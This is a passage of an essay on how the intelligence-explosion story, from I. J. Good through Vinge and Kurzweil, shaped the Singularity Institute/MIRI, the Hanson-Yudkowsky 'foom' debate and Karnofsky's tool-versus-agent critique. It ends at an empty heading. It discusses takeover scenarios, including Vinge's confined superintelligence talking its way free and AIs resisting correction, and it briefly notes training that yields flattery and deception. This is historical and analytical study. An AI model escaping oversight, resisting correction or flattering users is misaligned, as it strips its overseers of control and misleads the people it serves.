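# How stories of an intelligence explosion shaped the priorities of AI safety organisations

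## The story and its sources, 1965 to 1999

The singularity narrative is a story about the future in which artificial intelligence (AI) passes human ability, improves itself rapidly and causes an irreversible break in history, for good or ill. It centres on an intelligence explosion, a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, so that each gain speeds up the next. The result is superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. A few mathematicians, inventors and science-fiction writers developed the story between the 1950s and the 1990s. From 2000 onwards, people gave it as their reason for founding organisations, donating money and choosing careers.

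Most of those organisations now belong to the field of AI safety, which tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The work includes research on alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or humanity intend), tests for dangerous abilities, defences against misuse, and advice on law and company policy. Much of it does not depend on the idea of a singularity. For example, an engineer does not need an opinion about superintelligence to test whether a chatbot will help a burglar.

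Many of the field's early staff came from the rationalist community, which grew around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, and the forum LessWrong, which opened in 2009. Rationalists study how people reason badly and try to reason better, with heavy use of probability, and they have regularly discussed superintelligent AI from the start. Effective altruism, which took shape in Oxford at about the same time, is a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good and to direct money and careers towards them. Its first large cause was global poverty. Many effective altruists, though by no means all, also hold longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, usually because far more people may live in later centuries than are alive now. On that view, an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently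 ruining humanity's prospects, can outweigh almost any present harm. Longtermists therefore had a strong motive to examine any story in which AI ends human history.

### Good's argument, premise by premise

Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism. His *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) outlined how a good enough machine would design a better one, leading to an "explosion" and then to either utopia or extermination for people. The version usually quoted is a single paragraph in his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

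1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An intelligence explosion would then follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

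The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the step from a machine that surpasses people to one that surpasses itself. If people designed the machine, and it is a better designer than they are, then it can design a machine better than any that people can design, and so better than itself. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) contains a fuller reconstruction of the argument, in which the opening premise, that human-level AI will come at all, needs separate support. Chalmers offered two grounds for it. The brain appears to be a machine, which engineers could in principle copy, and evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people with foresight should be able to produce it too. He also noted that the process might be possible and still not happen. A war might stop it, people might ban the research, or the machines might have no inclination to build successors.

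The argument depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10 per cent gain in intelligence allows only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent in the one after, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point and no intelligence explosion occurs. Chalmers thought this thesis was the most promising part of the argument for an opponent to challenge.

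Good was less certain than his famous paragraph suggests. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with "merely fantastically useful" machines, but he gave better than even odds that no ceiling existed. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, though people who cite him as a prophet of AI risk tend to present his view differently. Chalmers and the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), both end their quotations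 of the famous paragraph just before its condition about docility.

### What Vinge and Kurzweil added

The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue. Von Neumann meant ordinary progress. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied the word to superhuman intelligence. In a 1983 magazine piece, which Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* reprints in part, he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see past.

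In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He listed four routes (single computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, and improved human biology), so the event did not depend on AI research alone. He thought Good had captured the essence of runaway growth in intelligence but avoided its worst consequence, which was that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

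Vinge then argued that neither locking the machine up nor banning the research would work. On confinement, he asked readers to imagine themselves as prisoners at home, with captors who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, such prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. A ban would fail because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that whoever banned the research would merely hand the lead to someone else. He conceded that the singularity might never happen, for instance if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, but he held that if it could happen, it would. People could still "establish initial conditions", as someone might choose where to start an avalanche, so an organisation that wanted to act on the story would have to try to influence those conditions.

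The American inventor Ray Kurzweil told a much more optimistic version. In March 1999, while promoting his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he said in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* that by 2029 it would be possible to scan a person's brain and re-create its processes in a computer. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) sets out the theory behind such dates. It argues that throughout the history of technology, each stage of progress supplies the tools for the next, so the rate of progress doubles about every ten years. By this reasoning, the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the 2001 rate. Kurzweil's best-known dates are 2029 for an AI that can do everything a human can and 2045 for the Singularity (*Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025).

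In Kurzweil's story, people merge with their machines rather than face them as a rival species. He considers civilisation still human even when most of its intelligence is no longer biological. Because the machine is then largely us, Good's question of how to keep it under control becomes less pressing.

### Three meanings of one word

By the 2000s, "singularity" stood for at least three ideas, which Yudkowsky (2007) sorted into schools. Kurzweil's accelerating change is the claim that technological progress feeds on itself and speeds up. Vinge's event horizon is a point beyond which prediction fails, because predicting what a smarter mind will do would require being equally smart. The intelligence explosion is Good's feedback loop.

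The three ideas support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. Anyone who extends a smooth curve of computing progress to 2099 is predicting what a world of superhuman minds will be like, which is impossible if there is an event horizon. They are also assuming that progress stays on its old curve after such minds take over the research, whereas an intelligence explosion would push it above that curve. Kurzweil saw the first conflict and rejected the event horizon, writing that people have enough power of abstraction to say meaningful things about life beyond it.

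None of the three has to be a singularity in the mathematical sense, where a quantity becomes infinite at a finite time. Walsh points out that exponential growth never does this, and Kurzweil agreed that growth would stay finite, even if it looked vertical to the people living through it.

Someone who believes in accelerating change should watch the trends and prepare society to adapt. A strict believer in the event horizon has little reason to plan for what lies beyond it. Only the intelligence explosion makes the outcome depend almost entirely on the design of the first system able to improve itself, and only that version makes a small research group working on the design look like a sensible answer.

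### What the god scenario adds

Michael Wulfsohn gave the name "god scenario" to the strongest version of the story, in which one superintelligence arrives suddenly, holds complete power over humanity, and then saves or destroys it. This version goes well beyond Good's argument because it requires four further claims, any of which can be false while the other three are true.

Good's premises do not imply that an intelligence explosion would be sudden, although he expected medicine and other sciences to make giant strides every month once the machines took over. To argue for speed, Chalmers had to add the premise that the machines would run on hardware much faster than brains. Even then, he claimed only that superintelligence would follow "within decades", though he allowed that years would be a reasonable guess. The passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called takeoff,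 which is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years or longer. In 1996, Yudkowsky argued for a very fast takeoff. He reasoned that if AIs do the research, computing speed doubles after two years, then after one, then after six months, and so on, which gives infinitely many doublings in four years. He later gave up that argument. Even a takeoff that lasted twenty years could end with a single machine in charge.

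The idea of a single winner is another addition to Good's argument. In 1962 Good imagined the first two machines in America and Russia. He recommended that there eventually be only one, under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict, though he also guessed, half in jest, that the two would meet at a summit conference and join themselves together. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) considers an explosion in which a society of AIs cooperates and competes over resources. Yudkowsky himself included a section on local and distributed explosions in a later paper on the economics of the process, since Good's premises leave open which would occur. If a dozen systems reached superhuman intelligence in the same week, they might still hold complete power over humanity between them.

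The story also assumes near-unlimited power. People care about an intelligence explosion because other capacities might grow with it, such as the capacity to do science, make weapons or take over the world. Chalmers stressed that these capacities grow only to the extent that they are correlated with the self-amplifying one, and whether they are is an open question in each case. Vinge's prisoner is the best early argument that they would grow together, but it is about escaping from a house, and power over every government and army on Earth would take far more. A machine might also arrive suddenly and have no rival, lack anything like complete power, and still start a war that ruins everyone.

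The remaining claim is that the outcome is total, either salvation or extinction. This claim appears in Good's 1959 report, but it isn't part of his 1965 argument, which doesn't depend on it. Vinge described extinction and a golden age with near-immortality, but also minds of roughly human ability doing menial work inside larger systems, and unaltered people living on under benign treatment. A machine with complete power could leave most of human life largely unchanged, and a total outcome could happen without such a machine. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger lies in the power superintelligence would confer and in the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not any AI escapes control.

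If each of the four claims has a 70 per cent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 24 per cent, before allowing for any doubt about Good's own premises. In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Wulfsohn (2018) put the chance well below half but admitted that the scenario had still dominated his thinking.

### Narrative, hypothesis and forecast

That gap between what people think likely and what occupies their minds is one reason to distinguish three things. A hypothesis, such as the proportionality thesis, is a claim that could turn out false and whose premises a critic can attack one at a time. A forecast adds a date and, ideally, a probability. Estimates of when a given level of AI will arrive are now called timelines, and the early ones have a poor record. Good guessed 1978 in his 1962 essay, and in 1965 thought an ultraintelligent machine more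 probable than not before 2000. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay put the singularity at 2021. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

Good's argument contains no date, so the missed dates did not refute it. They should, however, have lowered confidence in whatever method produced them. Chalmers saw the failures of past AI optimism as a reason to reassess prior beliefs.

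A narrative is a sequence of events with a turning point and an ending, and often a part for the listener to play. It may well be true, but it is harder to give up than a forecast, because a believer can change the date or the mechanism and keep the plot. The Singularity Institute, the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, was aware that it could be accused of storytelling. In a summary of its position, it said it was interested in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling" and disclaimed any knowledge of exactly when the intelligence explosion would occur, though the wording implied that it would.

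### How to tell whether the story made a difference

Finding the singularity narrative in a founder's essays does not show that it decided how the organisation spent its money. Three tests get closer.

- Did the organisation's own documents give the story as their reason? Research agendas and explanations of grants count for more here than speeches. Documents can mislead in both directions, since a charity may play the story up for donors who love it and play it down for officials who find it strange.
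- Did priorities move when the story changed? If researchers stopped expecting a fast takeoff and the organisation carried on exactly as before, the fast takeoff was probably not what held its plans in place.
- Could evidence or money explain the choice as well? A laboratory may study deception by AI systems because an old argument predicted it, or because its own systems have deceived their testers. A company may talk about superintelligence because its leaders believe in it, or because investors do.

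The last test is the hardest to apply to the present, because evidence and money are both plentiful and either could explain a great deal. It is much easier to apply to 2000, when both were scarce.

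## The Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2013

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence began with little money and no self-improving machine to study, so its founders' reasons are easier to trace than those of most later organisations. Yudkowsky found the story of an intelligence explosion in a library book. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled reading Vinge's remark that history would reach a place where "extrapolation breaks down". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he had found his life's work. He published "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, when he was 17.

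In the essay, Yudkowsky accepted the strict form of Vinge's event horizon and called it futile to discuss life after the singularity, but still concluded that people should hurry towards it. In *Sites* (1996), the mailing-list post that announced the essay, he offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

### The plan and the founding

In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky proposed to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time to improve itself further. He set 2010 as the target date but preferred 2005, because he expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, to become capable of wiping out humanity, and he thought that a superhuman mind offered the best protection. Existential risk was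 therefore part of the plan from the start, as a reason to build AI sooner.

Yudkowsky did not think any single project could afford to write a whole mind. He planned for volunteers to develop the core of the system as open-source software, and expected an industry to grow around it because the early versions would make ordinary programs cheaper to write and debug. A non-profit institute would pay for the first prototype and the final project. The machine would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". Yudkowsky expected the institute to start with one or two developers and to live mainly on donations from Silicon Valley millionaires. He also wanted supporters to be ready to oppose regulation of AI, or to evade it by moving the project to Australia or China.

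*The next 100 months*, an imagined timeline from late 1999, includes a Singularity Institute that announces an AI test in July 2007 and starts running a seed AI in January 2008. Yudkowsky founded the actual institute on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel), according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By September he had declared large parts of the plan obsolete. He now believed that a private team could build the seed AI in three stages, without an industry or open-source volunteers. He was very confident. When he announced a new version of his design in *SITE* (2000) that May, he told readers that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived".

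Many accounts describe the institute's first mission as hastening AI, but its tax filings for 2000 to 2006, as Timelines Wiki reports them, give its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". An April 2001 announcement, Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, helps to reconcile the two. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that the long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by building the seed AI that would become the first superhuman AI. He also listed Friendly AI among the subjects that the institute was analysing and had begun to promote to other AI projects.

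The institute set out to build a superintelligence itself, and by spring 2001 it also said the machine had to be friendly. The tax filings cannot show that friendliness was part of the mission in July 2000, because a charity completes its return after the year has ended. The plan that led to the founding is mostly about speed. None of these documents describes an organisation meant to restrain AI.

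### Why Yudkowsky stopped expecting a moral machine

Yudkowsky at first assumed that a superintelligence would be good without anyone having to make it so. This requires that there are moral truths which a clever enough mind would discover, and that any mind which discovered them would act on them. He gave up the view in stages. In 2001 he still regarded Friendly AI as something to do "just to be sure", as he put it in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), and did not claim to know whether a superintelligence could really have a pointless goal.

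He wrote that he changed his mind because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write in about 2002. The plot involved a physical effect that forced a particular outcome without any thought. He already had two other examples of processes that produce unlikely results, human intelligence and natural selection, and he now saw that all three push the future into a narrow range of possibilities. An AI would do this by predicting which actions lead to which outcomes and choosing the action whose outcome ranks highest. The ranking is a separate part of the machine, so a better predictor reaches the top-ranked outcome more reliably, whatever that outcome is, but predicting well does not make the ranking humane.

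He then looked again at the goal system he had designed in 1997 and decided that it would have exterminated humanity. Roughly, it would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

A commenter called Roko objected that not every mind works by ranking outcomes and pursuing the best, and that there was no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to end up that way. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not work like that but kept the conclusion. The argument gives a good reason to doubt that intelligence guarantees morality, but it is much less useful for judging how likely a given method of building AI is to produce a machine with terrible goals, since that would depend on the method.

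Yudkowsky's change of mind moved the institute from writing code towards theory. He still expected an intelligence explosion, but he now expected it to end badly unless someone solved a hard problem first. In the discussion of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), a reader quotes his account of the moment when he had to tell himself "I'm not ready." Until then he had meant to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money. In 2001 the institute had begun work on Flare, the programming language he had proposed in *The Plan to Singularity*, and in 2003 it cancelled the project. Technical difficulties contributed to that decision, but the timing is consistent with his change of mind also playing a part.

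Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, argued in the same discussion that this was a poor strategy. He wrote that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things and take so long that someone else would build the first powerful system, leaving the work unlikely to affect humanity's future. Yudkowsky replied that "do the right thing" was the whole design, so friendliness was not a part to be added to a finished AI. He had also noticed AI researchers using the fear of losing the race to justify going ahead without understanding even the basic problems. Legg's objection is strong against a plan to build the first powerful system but weaker against a plan to work out ideas that whoever builds it could use, and the institute had not settled for that second role.

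The Singularity Institute still hoped to build general AI. In 2007 it hired Ben Goertzel, who was trying to do so, as director of research, and the next year it helped to start OpenCog, his open-source AI project. Notes from a February 2011 meeting, published by Open Philanthropy (2011), record that Yudkowsky was going to a conference to make contacts for an eventual Friendly AI team.

### Friendly AI

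*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI as AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, from the point where it is advanced enough to make real-world plans, however far it develops after that. The term describes how the AI behaves and does not mean that engineers should copy the human instinct for friendship.

The reasoning behind this work began with the story of an AI that improves itself and quickly surpasses human ability. Its makers could then no longer outwit it, so a safeguard that relied on the machine having limited intelligence or false beliefs would eventually fail. Yudkowsky ruled out both kinds of safeguard, and thought it prudent to assume that force would fail too. Safety would therefore depend on the machine's own goals. They would have to stay the same while it rewrote the rest of itself, and they would have to be right the first time, because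 nobody could correct a more powerful machine that resisted correction. The people with the right design would also have to finish before someone else built a self-improving machine without such goals.

Much of the institute's reasoning depended on the god scenario, in which one system quickly becomes far more powerful than any other. If takeoff were slow, engineers could find a fault in one system and fix it in the next. If several systems had similar power, the others might stop one whose goals were bad. In the god scenario there would be no chance to correct a mistake, so the institute worked on the theory of goals before any advanced system existed to test it on.

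In 2001 Yudkowsky was fairly hopeful about this theory. He considered the objection that an AI told to solve a mathematical problem might convert the solar system into computers, killing everyone. He answered that the example is frightening because everyone who hears it knows that this would be unfriendly. An AI that fully understood the judgement people use to recognise such cases might not need a long list of prohibitions. Ideally, it would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers had been wrong about what that was.

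### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

By 2004 Yudkowsky was gloomier. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) divided Friendly AI into three problems. The first is to keep a precisely specified goal constant in a machine that modifies itself, which he thought relatively straightforward in theory. The second is to choose something good for the machine to do. The third and hardest is to specify goals in a way that does not automatically wipe out the human species. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

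Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) was Yudkowsky's answer to the second problem only. He explained it with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky would call box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew the facts.

CEV applies this idea to everyone at once. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. It would then act where those wishes agree. Strength of feeling would count as well as numbers, so a firm preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent.

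Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be cautious. It should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If humanity's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can understand today, that might justify protecting existing cheesecakes but not filling people's lives with them. Where people's wishes were too contradictory or unpredictable, an AI in early development should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

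No one could program CEV as Yudkowsky described it. At the crucial step, where knowledge of Fred's brain becomes an account of what Fred would want, he wrote that the AI does "something complicated". He also told readers not to spend much time on the subject. He wrote that arguing about what a friendly machine should do was easy and fun, but that the designer's intentions would make no difference without a solution to the technical problems.

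The proposal is nonetheless the clearest example of how far the story shaped the institute's thinking. Only someone who expects one machine to have power over everybody has to work out, before switching it on, what all of humanity would want after centuries of reflection. An AI that shares the world with governments, courts and other AIs just needs goals that suit its job.

### Donors, conferences and recruits

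Money is a poor explanation for any of this early work, because the institute had so little. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's study of the institute's tax filings, reports that it ended 2004 with about $32,000. Yudkowsky lived on research grants from the institute between 2002 and 2005 and later on a salary. According to the study, he could have earned a fair amount more as a programmer.

Yudkowsky's forecast about Silicon Valley millionaires proved much more accurate than the one about 2010. The institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and that December PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 in donations. Donors met the target by February 2006, when Thiel joined the institute's board of advisers. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000 and two other donors gave $198,000 between them, and these three gifts made up most of its donations that year.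 Jaan Tallinn, who helped to develop Skype, and Edwin Evans ran another matching challenge, for $125,000, in the winter of 2010–11. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the Thiel Foundation among donors who have given at least $500,000.

Thiel and Kurzweil also helped the institute to launch the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that began as a one-day event at Stanford University in May 2006. Later summits took place around the Bay Area and in New York. Admission was free until 2008, when the institute started to charge fees and accept sponsors, and in 2010 the event made a surplus. The talks went well beyond Friendly AI to cover brains, human enhancement and the future of technology, and the speakers were often more optimistic than Yudkowsky. In its 2011 strategic plan, the institute justified the summit by saying that it was starting to make a profit and was reaching more people.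 The institute's need for donors explains the summit at least as well as the story of an intelligence explosion does.

The institute found most of its recruits through Yudkowsky's writing about rationality. In 2003 he told a mailing list that the institute needed bright programmers, and that he planned a book about rationality to attract them. He wrote the material as blog posts instead, first on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, and then, from 2009, on LessWrong. That year the institute also began inviting visiting fellows for several weeks at a time, and many of them had first heard of it through LessWrong. The 2011 plan describes the site and the wider rationalist community as a resource for recruiting supporters. Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction, also brought in money. At least four of the major donors of 2013 first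 came across the institute through it.

Some of these readers asked the charity evaluator GiveWell whether the institute was a good use of charitable money. In *Singularity Summit* (2010), a GiveWell writer reported that several people had asked for its opinion. The writer knew of the issue only from the two blogs and from talking to Michael Vassar, the institute's president, but was interested in a community where so many people thought critically about how to do the most good. The institute had attracted an audience that cared about effective giving but had not yet agreed on what to think of its work.

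### The change of name

In December 2012 the institute sold the summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation in California. It had already handed its rationality training to the new Center for Applied Rationality. On 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

MIRI said it had agreed to change its name as part of the sale, so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. It said researchers had also told it that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and that an organisation's activities might change. It added that the new name suited its growing emphasis on technical research. It did not mention the long critique that Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell had published the previous May.

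Yudkowsky had his own objections to the old name. He wrote on his website that "Singularity" had a much narrower meaning when the institute began and had since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations". He later told the science writer John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he had stopped using the word because people had given it too many incompatible meanings. He also rejected much of Kurzweil's version. He thought nobody could predict when AI would arrive from trends in computing power, and that it was false to tell people they were heading for wonderful times by default.

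MIRI said its mission remained the same. In its new mission statement, it promised to do research, raise awareness, advise others and, "as necessary", build a superhuman intelligence with humane and stable goals. Two days after announcing the new name, it published *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, a book by its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser.

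## Early disputes over the story and the plans built on it, 2008 to 2013

The institute's plan assumed that one AI would suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else. Robin Hanson, on whose blog Yudkowsky was writing, thought this very unlikely. They argued about it there in a long series of posts in late 2008, and debated it again in person in June 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), an e-book from the institute, contains both exchanges. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself at great speed.

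Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machine minds to transform the world. Olle Häggström (2013) summarised how their views differed. Hanson expected engineers to copy human brains into software, which would make minds cheap to duplicate and quickly change the labour market and the whole economy. Yudkowsky gave more weight to an intelligence explosion, after which one AI could take over the world within weeks or even hours.

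### Hanson's doubts about a single winner

Hanson argued from the history of economic growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, about every 1,000 years under farming, and about every 15 years after industry arrived. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, but the whole economy would share in that growth. No single farm or factory took over the world in the earlier jumps, because other people copied what worked, bought it, or hired someone who knew how to do it. Hanson expected AI to spread the same way. He thought a capable mind would need many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, which many firms would develop and sell to one another, so no one project could outpace all the rest combined.

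Yudkowsky replied that the human brain had stayed much the same through all of that history, whereas an AI able to redesign itself could improve its own ability to invent, and each improvement would help it find the next. He compared this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction grows by itself once each fission causes, on average, even slightly more than one other. A project that crossed such a threshold shortly before its rivals might gain more in a week than they could in years. He also doubted that rivals could use parts of its work, since what one AI had learned might be useless to an AI with a different design.

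Hanson saw a less than 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10 per cent. A 10 per cent chance easily justifies years of work on the goals of the first such system. Hanson's figure might still justify a few specialists, given the stakes, but the future he pictured calls for different work. If many firms and AIs gain power together, law, property and trade, which already let people with conflicting values live side by side, matter more than the values of any one machine.

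Neither man had much evidence. Hanson relied on a handful of past transitions, and Yudkowsky on analogies with things that were not AI. A writer for Econlib, an economics site, agreed with Hanson that superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, if it arrived at all, but was surprised that he found it plausible. So far, several companies have built AI systems of similar ability within months of one another, partly by using each other's published ideas, much as Hanson would have expected. But they did so without copying brains, and Yudkowsky has since said that AI in the 2010s became general faster and earlier than even he had argued. The disagreement has continued. In *Robin Hanson & Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk* (2024), Hanson still put the chance of AI doom below 1 per cent, while Shapira put it at around 50 per cent.

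### What would the money buy?

Holden Karnofsky's job at GiveWell was to work out what a charity would do with a donation. In May 2011 he put this question by phone to Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's main supporters. Dario Amodei, a scientist who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains an edited version of the call and six weeks of emails.

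Karnofsky asked whether the institute had produced any papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn said he knew little of its research, and that its most important contribution by far had been to point out the problem. He hoped for tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to behave abnormally. Karnofsky thought this was like trying to design Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn answered that he put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits, so he thought like someone with a terminal illness, who would rather look for a cure at a poor time than do nothing.

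Tallinn also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei doubted the comparison, saying that there might be no bomb, or that it might look quite different from what they imagined, and that the actions they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Karnofsky added that people who know nothing about bombs may be unable to think of anything useful to tell the bomb squad, and in that case should work on other important problems.

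Tallinn's argument from urgency shows that the problem deserves attention if the risk is as large as he thought, but not that a particular team can do anything about it yet. Karnofsky was willing to accept Tallinn's estimate of at least a 10 per cent chance of general AI within two decades. But he expected teams of people and specialised AIs to become very powerful before any AI could manage alone. Such a team, he argued, could redo the institute's work in a fraction of the time, or change the world so much that the work no longer applied.

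Even if general AI came suddenly, Karnofsky expected it to resemble Google Maps. He sketched a short program that predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores the outcomes against what the user wants, and reports the best action without carrying it out. Tallinn replied that anyone could connect this to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the next step and then carried out that step. For example, the master program might query it for the data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the system would be enormously dangerous, but mainly because a greedy owner could use it to seize power. He saw no reason why such a person would consult research on friendliness.

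Near the end, Tallinn restated Karnofsky's position as at least 99 per cent confidence that the first general AI would only give advice, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to build a different kind of AI. Tallinn gave this less than a 10 per cent chance because it had "too many ANDs". Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his view but was close enough for the time being. A year later, Karnofsky made much the same complaint about the institute as Tallinn had made about his position.

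### An AI built to be friendly

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. He considered existential risk a promising cause, but he thought that if the institute's work affected the risk of human extinction at all, it would increase that risk. He later changed his mind about AI and directed large sums to work on it.

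Karnofsky first argued that the institute's plan would be dangerous even if it succeeded in building its AI. He imagined that it had built a vastly superhuman AI, had a formal argument that the AI's goals were Friendly, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check the argument. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent if someone then switched the AI on. The proof might contain an error, or its definition of safety might leave something out, as still happens in cryptography after decades of practice. The AI might also have the correct goal but a wrong model of the world. By the institute's own reasoning, even a small mistake would probably be fatal, and there would be no trial run to find it.

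Muehlhauser, the institute's director, accepted most of this and listed more ways to fail. He argued that people should still try, because otherwise they would almost certainly get an AI with bad goals. That argument holds only if there is no safer kind of AI to build instead.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky thought general AI could be built as a tool instead of an agent. By his definition, a tool works out the best action for some purpose and describes it to the user, while an agent also carries it out. He saw no reason for a tool to deceive anybody, since it has no aim of its own that deception would serve. He thought people could also use a tool to test ideas about safe goals before giving those goals to an agent. He wrote that almost all existing software could run as a tool, yet the institute had published practically nothing on why general AI would be different.

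In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) mostly disputed how much would change if developers built an adviser instead of an agent. He argued that an adviser that could plan better than any human would still need a model of the world, a way to recognise what its user wanted, and a way to search through too many plans to check individually. Building these safely would take nearly the same specialists as building an agent. He conceded that if the AI never modified itself, one part of the problem would disappear, and he would put less effort into the mathematics of machines that reason about themselves.

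He also argued that it is hard to make an AI's advice safe. To cure cancer, an AI might recommend a DNA sequence that no human could check. If its designers rewarded it for predictions that people understood and that came true, it might do something worse, as in an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI tells him that he will certainly die soon, he kills himself, and the disease is gone at no cost.

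Yudkowsky answered the charge of neglect by saying that many respected people had proposed obvious solutions to AI risk, and hardly any had proposed this one. He also disputed that software usually needs a person's approval before it acts. Cars adjust their fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs buy and sell shares in microseconds. He argued that people remove the human from the loop whenever getting the human's advice is more trouble than it is worth. Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could still build an agent.

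Today's AI agents are the best evidence on this dispute. Most consist of a language model, trained to predict text and then to be useful, and a fairly simple program that repeatedly calls the model and carries out the actions it proposes, such as running code or sending messages. This is close to Tallinn's "master" program. Karnofsky had expected people not to build such agents until they were very confident that it was safe, but companies built them while their methods of control were still imperfect, because an agent that works alone saves its user so much time. His belief that a tool has no reason to mislead also looks weaker now, because training that rewards answers people like can produce flattery and false confidence even in a system that only talks.

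Karnofsky was more accurate about where such systems would come from. People trained language models, at first used them mainly to answer questions, and learned from their mistakes. The models did not begin as a small program rewriting its own code in isolation. Safety researchers can now experiment on capable systems and use them as assistants, as he had hoped. It is less clear that this made all the earlier theory pointless, as he had predicted, since researchers still have to decide what to test for.

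### How much the plan assumed

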